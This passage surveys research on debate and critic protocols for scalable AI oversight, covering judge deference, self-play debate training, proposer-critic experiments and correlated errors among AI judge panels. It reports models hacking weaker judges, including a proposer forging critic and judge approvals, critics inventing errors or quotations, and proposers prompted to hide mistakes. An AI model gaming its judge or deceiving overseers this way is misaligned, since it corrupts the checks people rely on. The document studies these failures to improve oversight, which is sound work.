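Later results raise doubts about how independent even the successful judges were. With the critic present, those judges scored within three points of the critic. The larger Qwen pair's judge recognised 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but the researchers suspect that the judges were often just accepting the critic's verdict. If so, a developer who trusts the critic could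 use its verdict directly. A judge is most useful when nobody can trust the critic, and it must then be able to reject a bad critique.

### A critic without an adversary's incentives

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this arrangement was a grading aid rather than adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer and neither model had been trained to defeat the other. Oversight has to work against a model that is trying to win, so on this view the experiment left out the feature that most needs testing.

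The researchers accepted that their version was closer to collaboration than to a zero-sum contest. They had let the critic choose its position to match the freedom the proposer has in consultancy. They also described a reward they might use in training, under which one model gains and the other loses if they disagree. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong. This would discourage false agreement, but only if someone can later discover the error. They plan to train models under both this reward and a zero-sum one.

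The same researcher questioned the use of macro-F1, because it favours a judge that accepts and rejects solutions in more equal numbers, even if it is guessing. When half the solutions are correct, for example, random guessing scores 50% if the judge accepts half of them and about 40% if it accepts nine in ten. The reply to this objection was stronger, because the different acceptance rates would account for only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on programming. Ordinary accuracy also rose by 7.6 points in that case, and by nearly 11 for the Gemini and Claude pairs. These results are good evidence that critiques help some weak judges, but they don't show what happens once a critic is rewarded for winning.

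### An opponent as a brake on optimisation

A 2026 version of the image experiment by Irving and colleagues does include a true adversary. Its judge is a small neural network that sees four of an image's 36 cells and must identify what the image shows. A lone consultant names a class, such as the digit 7, and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, one player names a class and a second player chooses some of the cells to undermine that claim. The researchers calculated the best moves instead of training the players, and varied how hard the players optimised, from choosing cells at random to always choosing the most effective ones.

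The experiments used digits, clothing and photographs, each in an ordinary version and one that made simple visual cues useless. As the consultant optimised harder, accuracy fell on all six sets, by between 3.1% and 22.8%, because the consultant was finding cells that misled the judge. Debate's accuracy stayed about the same, so with fully optimised players it was 4.8% to 22.9% ahead.

Almost all of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared debate with a baseline that uses no optimisation. In this baseline, a consultant considers random sets of cells and names the class the judge favours most, which is roughly an ensemble of the judge's own verdicts. Debate never beat it by more than 2.9%. The researchers therefore interpret the opponent mainly as a regulariser, which stops a system from exploiting the quirks of its reward. This is useful against judge hacking, but it is much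 less than a second adviser should add according to complexity theory.

The result depends on the choice of judge and task. The researchers trained the judge on random cells, and a few random cells of an image are often informative, which made the ensemble hard to beat. Random sentences from a long proof would be much less useful. When the researchers trained judges on the evidence each method produced, debate did about as well as consultancy, though they don't rule out a larger advantage elsewhere. The original 2018 study compared debate with random pixels, not with a consultant, so it couldn't separate the effect of opposition from the effect of choosing evidence well.

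### Opposition from the same model

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) at Microsoft Research removed the second model in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They wanted to teach models when to stand by an answer and when to change it. Before training, two small models changed their answers too readily. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time when it was initially right and a challenger was wrong, and 84.1% of the time when it was initially wrong and the challenger was right. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%.

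During training, a model answers a question and then argues against its own answer in a separate context, without knowing whether it was right. It then returns to its first role, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and gives a final answer. A program checks the first answer, the judgment and the final answer against the answer key. The model receives the same penalty for abandoning a correct answer as for rejecting a correct challenge. It gets no reward for the opposing argument, so it has no incentive to make that argument easier to rebut.

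The researchers tested the trained models with challenges from 17 sources, including eleven frontier models. Against those eleven, the self-disagreement models abandoned correct answers less often than models with more ordinary training, by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma. They kept their advantage against challengers that were not used in training, including stronger models.

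Several controls suggest that the disagreement mattered. Training for accuracy alone, on the same data, improved the models' first answers but not their responses to challenges. Asking an untrained model to reconsider, or taking a vote of many samples, didn't improve responses to challenges either. When Abbasloo and Cheng removed the content of the opposing arguments and the part of the reward that depended on it, the gain shrank by half to two thirds. Because they removed both at once, the contribution of the arguments alone is uncertain. The remaining gain must have come from something else in the training, such as practice in answering again after opposition.

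So useful opposition doesn't have to come from another model, although another model might still add something. The training also didn't separate the effect of conflict from that of extra computation, because the model writes three texts for each attempt, while ordinary training needs one. And because an answer key supplied the reward, the method doesn't show how a supervisor could train a model on questions whose answers nobody knows.

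### AI reviewers who read each other's reviews

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a panel of different models corrects its members' mistakes when no program can check the answer. Up to eight models from different families reviewed each of 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The researchers compared the models' work with the records of human reviewers at four stages: independent review, the authors' rebuttal, discussion, and the final decision by an area chair.

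Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did, but combining eight models was only as good as combining 2.4 to 3.0 people. Together, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. The errors in the models' scores were also two to four times as correlated as the errors in the human reviewers' scores.

A simple calculation shows why more reviewers can add so little. If n reviewers are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

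n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. Discussion would help if it led reviewers to correct different mistakes. If it only makes them agree more, it can raise the correlation and leave the panel no better informed.

Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports that in the experiment, the models' ratings moved closer together when they read each other's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. In another test from the same report, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Conference decisions are an imperfect standard, so the models' decisions may have been better in some of these cases. The study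 also doesn't show how many of the concerns raised only by the models were valid.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and telling the panel not to conform. None of them both restored independent judgement and made the panel's scores more accurate.

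## Whether the signal survives training against it

In most debate experiments so far, the debaters were told to argue but were not trained to win. Training them to win changes what the judge sees. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong solutions, but 90% of wrong solutions that include a claim that an expert has checked them. If one wrong solution in a hundred includes this claim, the judge accepts 10.8% of wrong solutions overall and would look fairly reliable in a test. Training rewards the claim whenever it persuades the judge, so the claim becomes more common. Once every wrong solution includes it, the same judge accepts 90% of wrong solutions to the same problems.

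An opponent could tell the judge that no expert checked anything. But training also rewards the opponent for whatever gets a solution rejected, and an easily impressed judge may reject correct solutions after an emphatic attack. A test without training can't show which effect will be larger.

### Early self-play training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters to win. They used the same collection of stories as Michael and colleagues and again hid the text from the judge. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each assigned an answer to defend. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts because the untuned model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

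During training, the debater wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and the debate was played out from both. Each speech was scored by the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, and the debater learned to prefer the higher-scoring one. By the end, it won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. The debaters' training used no answer key. A consultant trained in much the same way also became more convincing, but the judge did not become more accurate.

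Little of debate's advantage seems to have come from refutation, the mechanism that is supposed to make debate work in theory. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, where neither side sees the other's case. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, also did as well as two-turn debates. A better explanation is that training taught the debaters to supply more evidence. After training, they quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants quoted fewer. The debaters' success with the judge they trained with also correlated almost perfectly with their success with a different judge, GPT-4o (0.98, against 0.51 for the consultants), so the consultants had probably learned tricks that worked mainly on their training judge.

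This experiment measured how well the judge chose between two given answers, but a developer who trains a model usually wants the model itself to give better answers.

### Training a proposer and a critic

Google DeepMind's study of August 2026, the one in which a model trained alone learned to hack its judge, measured exactly that. To see whether an opponent would reduce the hacking, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model as both proposer and critic on the same mathematics problems. One round of this game works as follows:

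1. The model, as proposer, reasons privately and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic loses reward for exceeding it.
3. The weaker judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
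4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge stays frozen, meaning that it never learns.

They compared this with a proposer trained only on the judge's verdicts and with one trained on the true answers, which gives a rough ceiling. The table shows each method's best accuracy, in per cent, on problems outside the training set.

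| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 | 75.9 |

The researchers report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Using one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

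That figure is less precise than it looks because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling's real value were at the lower end of the interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Staying near the peak

A two-point gain alone would be modest for training that is slower and more complicated. The stronger result is that the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak when it trained with a critic, whereas it fell after the peak when it trained alone.

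This matters because a developer would use an AI judge on tasks where nobody has the answers. The developer would see only the reward, which doesn't show when accuracy has peaked, so they could stop training at the right moment only by luck. If accuracy levels off instead of falling, stopping late does little harm, at least over runs as long as these.

Kenton and colleagues tracked judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects:

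MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.52. After more training, the model is no better at mathematics, but the judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.95, while the MCC drops to 0.15. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

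By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the lone proposer's solutions impersonated the judge or a nonexistent critic. In one problem, nine letters arrive in order on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 is already done. The model answered 128, then added imaginary remarks from a critic who could find no flaw and a judge who approved, including the words "Correct. Easy win." The real judge accepted the solution. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may receive it after typing some of the others.

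Tricks like this spread easily to new problems because they don't depend on the question. The same fake verdict can fool the judge every time, whereas solving new problems takes new mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems for training, models trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. The gap was smaller for models trained on reward from the judge.

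With a critic in the game, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts but stopped writing fake verdicts. Some critiques worked as they should in theory. In one solution, the proposer found a minimum by assuming that a quantity could reach its lowest conceivable value. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that it never could, and the judge rejected the solution.

### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

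The standard judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it didn't have to rely entirely on the debate. Kenton and colleagues weakened it by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The lone proposer then hacked the judge sooner. Adding a critique slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer answer the critique in a third turn slowed it further. With all three turns, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and two turns. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, the third turn had made no difference, presumably because there was little hacking left to prevent.

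The content of these debates was less encouraging, because the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides' exaggerations than when it saw only the critic's.

The researchers also instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, and its solutions sometimes mentioned that they were supposed to be wrong. But correct solutions won more votes, so training taught it to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer that wasn't given it. This happened with and without a critic, so the recovery is not specific to debate. Adding the critic again raised peak accuracy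 and made the judge harder to hack.

When both roles had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, the proposer still recovered, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed. Kenton and colleagues call the whole test relatively mild. The model was deceptive only because it was prompted to be, and a model that had learned to deceive for its own ends might not stop so easily.

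### Critics that hack the judge

All these results depended on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues write in their own account of the work that accuracy also collapsed during training. They now regard judge hacking as the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

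The critic's advantage comes partly from moving last. The proposer has to write a solution that holds up against any attack, whereas the critic reads the solution and then chooses an attack to fit it. If the proposer gets a rebuttal, it moves last instead and may simply gain the same advantage.

Word limits reduce the problem but don't remove it. When limited to 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy held up. Limits also restrict good critics, which can identify a wrong step in a hundred words but may need more to explain a subtle error to a judge that is weaker at mathematics.

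The judge is also part of the difficulty. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to label solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The model could evidently recognise many of the errors but struggled to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

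### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and saw much worse judge hacking. Its proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The game had a two-turn version, like the basic Google DeepMind game, and a four-turn version in which the critic spoke second and fourth.

In both versions, the proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of a proposer trained on the judge alone and that of one trained on the true answers. But in the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It would say in its first turn that a solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its last turn, when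 the proposer could no longer reply.

Solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a correct solution still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours it. But the critic may keep improving until the judge rejects everything, and training would then stall, as adversarial training does when one side always wins.

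A critic that hacks the judge gets correct solutions rejected. That is wasteful, but as long as wrong solutions are rejected even more often, it does less harm than hacking by a lone proposer, which reinforces wrong solutions.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Kenton and colleagues | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
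| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B itself |
| Problems | Hard for both the model and the judge | The harder part of MATH, an older test |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last turn | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Debate runs | Four for the main result | One random seed |

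Kenton and colleagues stress the choice of problems, pointing out that Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems before training. They think this is why the other team had to restrict Qwen's reasoning. The other team blames the rules of its own game, which never reward the critic for honesty and let it speak last.

Both explanations may be right, but the basic Google DeepMind game has the same two flaws in its rules, and its critics also made spurious attacks. Short critiques and a more capable judge probably limited the damage. When the other team used Qwen as the judge, it still rejected correct solutions more and more often, but the increase was slower. Debate gave no clear advantage in the proposer's accuracy with that judge either, because the judge was nearly perfect at the start without help.

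### A cheap stand-in for training

Testing every set of rules with a full training run would be expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute that involves no training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged the resulting debates, and the group calculated what would happen if each player used only its most successful attempts.

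The method is called best-of-n. It draws n solutions at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool holds N solutions and one of them ranks k-th from the bottom, the chance that the method picks it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore simulates training the proposer harder. For the critic, the method instead favours critiques that lower the judge's score.

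A critique can change which solution scores highest. Suppose a judge scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. If the best available critique lowers the first score to 0.2 and the second only to 0.6, selection favours the correct solution.

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, the same over-fitting to the judge that full training produces. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, the judge's score alone was already useful, but extra rounds still helped. On the Lean proofs, a critique reduced over-fitting, but adding a rebuttal then lowered accuracy.

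Extra rounds also add text, so the group ran a control in which the proposer could think for as many tokens as the longest full debate contained. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

The most surprising result is that choosing the critic's most effective critiques, instead of taking them as they came, did not measurably change the proposer's average accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain, although 30 randomly chosen questions showed a similar pattern. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, because they included a worked example on which the program failed.

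Even these examples could be unreliable. One program used an invented formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. A weak critique tested the formula on three points in a row, starting from the middle, and agreed with its answer of 6. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated 4 instead, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5 (one step to reach the first end, then four on average to reach the other), so the judge correctly rejected the program because of a wrong calculation.

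In a brief follow-up, the group found that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's score over many critiques. Picking the harshest critique added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This suggests a developer could get most of the value from an ordinary critic by asking it for several critiques.

In preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Both findings can be true if a fixed critic works until the proposer learns to get past it. Best-of-n selection treats each question separately, so it can't develop a trick that works on all of them, whereas full training can, as the fake verdicts showed. Neither result is firm enough to settle whether training the critic is worth the risk that it learns to hack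 the judge.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability. They found that the models learned almost nothing.

Guan and Hou used questions about long stories, with Llama 3.2 1B as both prover and estimator. Each debate began with the claim that a given answer was correct, and a vote among stronger models decided whether each subclaim was true. They trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability it gives that a subclaim is true, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. They rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for leading the debate to a correct answer. They updated the estimator five times for every update to the prover because, according to the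 theory, the estimator should adapt faster.

The theory relies on several assumptions, and they failed together. The estimator was supposed to give well-calibrated probabilities, but its score fluctuated without steady improvement. In a sample debate between 3-billion-parameter models, its estimates stayed near 50%, which earns a Brier score of about 0.25 whether or not the claim is true. The prover was supposed to produce subclaims that supported the main claim, but they often drifted away from it. This made the stronger models' verdicts less informative, which made both players' rewards noisier. The prover was also supposed to find the best response to the estimator, but it hardly changed from its starting point, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero.

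Guan and Hou conclude that the fault is structural, because an incentive that works for ideal players may give real models nothing they can learn from. The warning is fair, but the experiment is weak evidence that larger models would fail in the same way. The main models were tiny by current standards, the debates were shallow, and a run with 8-billion-parameter models took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Because the prover never learned to pursue its reward, the experiment also can't show how a prover that did so would behave. It didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws either, which are the problem this form of debate was meant to solve.

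They propose adding the pieces one at a time. Developers would first find subclaims whose truth they can check reliably, then collect sensible ways of splitting a claim, and then train the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate. They would then train the prover and estimator together, and test them with hidden flaws only if that worked.

### Changing what earns the critic its reward

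Most proposed repairs for ordinary debate try to remove the critic's incentive to raise spurious objections. The team that trained Qwen suggests penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides give their final statements simultaneously so that neither has the last word. It concedes that each fix may only lead to a subtler trick. The penalty also requires somebody to decide whether the proposer has really refuted the objection, and a proposer could learn to hack that decision.

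An outside check would be harder to fool. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic looks for a specific flaw in the model's output, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that a program handles badly. An external validator then checks whether the flaw is real, so the critic gains nothing by using emphatic language. However, the method requires such a validator, and debate is most needed on tasks that lack one.

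*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) drops the zero-sum contest between models. A critic comments on another model's draft, that model revises it, and a judge scores the whole exchange. The critic scores well if it identified a real weakness, the revision used its advice, and the weak part improved. This is a better incentive than winning, because a false objection shouldn't lead to a better draft. But the judge still decides what counts as a weakness or an improvement, so both models could gain from changes that only look good to the judge, whereas in a zero-sum game one model's gain would be the other's loss.

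Developers could also replace the single judge with several, which would help to the extent that the judges have different weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues mention new protocols and additional rules in the judge's instructions. They also want to move on to tasks without clear answers, such as judging the quality of writing, and suggest using the judgments of a stronger model that takes no part in the training in place of known correct answers. Results from mathematics may overstate how well debate works in general, since a judge can check a disputed step but may have only the debaters' rhetoric to go on in a dispute about style.

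### Whether the critic must be honest

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because after training a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. If the critic sometimes lies, the proposer has to write solutions clear enough to withstand the lies as well.

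This is reasonable up to a point. The Qwen experiment showed that solutions can improve even while the critic misleads the judge. But the training works only while correct solutions survive more often than wrong ones, and a developer without an answer key can't easily see that difference shrinking.

A more serious difficulty is that the same model acts as both critic and proposer in these experiments. Google DeepMind's default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. The critic learned to attack correct solutions anyway, because the reward depended only on winning. The developer therefore deploys a model that learned, through the same process, to ignore an instruction to deceive when acting as proposer and an instruction to be honest when acting as critic.

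Kenton and colleagues want debate mainly because models rewarded for bad behaviour in training may behave badly more generally. The same reasoning applies to a critic that earns reward by bluffing. Their experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, not whether the model became less honest in other situations. Using separate models for the two roles would keep the critic's learned behaviour out of the deployed model, but would need twice the memory.

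The critic's honesty also matters if a developer wants to use the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running the full debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour. A critic that has learned to object to everything would be little use for this, because it would object to good behaviour as well as bad.

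## Whether different models make different mistakes

A panel of judges is harder to hack than a single judge only if its members have different weaknesses. In the same way, a second model reveals the first one's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. If both make it, their answers match, and measures such as cross-model perplexity stay low because the second model assigns a high probability to the first one's answer. How often this happens depends on how accurate the models are and how much their mistakes overlap.

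### How error rates and correlation combine

Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. False agreement is the share that both accept. If the mistakes were independent, it would be p₁ × p₂. The difference between the real overlap and that product is the covariance of the two models' errors. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of an event that happens with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Gorbett and colleagues rearrange this to get

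false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the two square roots are 0.3 and about 0.218, so the formula becomes 0.005 + 0.065 × ρ. The table shows the results for a supervisor who checks every claim the models disagree on.

| Error correlation | False claims both models accept | Better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
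| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The correlation can't go above 0.69 here, because the worse model makes twice as many mistakes as the better one, so the better model can share at most half of them. Even a correlation of 0.3 hides about half of the better model's errors.

### More capable models and more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average match rate was 42% on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13% if models picked wrong options at random. On the smaller one it was 60%, compared with 33%.

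Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would give the same wrong answer more often than random picking predicts. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. On the larger leaderboard, wrong answers matched about 7 percentage points more often if the models came from the same company and 8 points more often if they shared an architecture. After allowing for these factors, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

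Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both tests, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

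Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of this trend. If the key is wrong on a question, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error, and this will happen more often as models improve. The models in both studies are far behind today's best, so the trend may have changed since.

Shared mistakes also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In a similar test by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a much smaller Qwen model right on 71% of open-ended questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%. On the multiple-choice versions, which have an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

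### Nine judges worth two votes

The panels of AI judges were worth fewer independent votes than they had members, because their errors were correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated this effective number of votes for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula was k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

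The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation where judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently, it was right about 94% of the time, the kind of gain expected from Condorcet's theorem. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions it beat the panel (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). A user would need some labelled examples to identify the best judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers.

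All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong, but they split between the two wrong answers, so a supervisor would at least have seen a conflict.

People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. To test whether difficulty could explain the shortfall, Kohli grouped the items by how much people had disagreed. Difficulty accounted for about 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer groups.

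A panel can be useful even if it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product data, for example whether a description supported the claim that a laptop stand was silver. They ran each model with three prompts, which gave 21 judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 votes, yet no single judge did better than the majority vote. Panels of three judges did better with three model families than with one family and three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%).

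Those accuracy figures somewhat favour the panel, because the labels came from the program that generated the examples, and an expert decided the final label only where the panel disagreed with the program. An expert who checked 400 of the other cases found 12 wrong labels. None were among the 100 sampled cases where all the judges agreed, so unanimity was a better sign of correctness here than in Kohli's experiment. Checking a stated fact against a product description leaves less room for interpretation than deciding what a sentence implies.

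The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces error, not how accurate each judge is. A second effective vote can help a panel of equally good judges, but if one judge is clearly better than the rest, including the others may only make the result less accurate.

### Models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairing models from different companies, using 15 open-weight models from five families to judge claims from five datasets. They took some of the verdicts from probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe uses logistic regression to fit a boundary between true and false claims.

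| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Models from different families had less correlated errors than models from the same family, but they accepted nearly as many of the same false claims. This is because about half of the false agreement came from the p₁p₂ term in the formula, the overlap expected by chance, which doesn't depend on the correlation.

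A less accurate partner can also cancel the benefit of less correlated errors. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both would then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model would lower this to 8.2% if the correlation fell to 0.26. If the replacement instead accepted 25% of false claims, at the same correlation of 0.26, the figure would be 9.5%.

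This happened to some extent in the experiment, because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Excluding them removed the accuracy gap, but false agreement still fell by less than a point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic probes.

Individual pairs of models varied far more than this, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A model's maker is therefore a weak guide for a developer choosing a second model. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better model's mistakes.

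Accuracy made a larger difference. False agreement was 13.3% for the models' own yes-or-no answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes, after an adjustment so that both accepted the same share of claims. Nearly all of the improvement came from chance overlap, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation was almost the same (4.0% and 3.7%). The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because only they were trained on labelled claims.

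### Shared errors that show up as contradictions

All these measurements need an answer key. Without one, agreement between two models normally can't prove that either is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by pairing each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, even if we don't know which claim is false. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

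The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. The rate of false agreement must be at least that high. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6% and the rate of false agreement is 10%.

The lower bound misses pairs in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The model's verdicts on such a pair are consistent, so without the answer they look the same as correct ones. The researchers prove that no better lower bound is possible from the verdicts alone, because swapping which claim is true would leave every observation unchanged.

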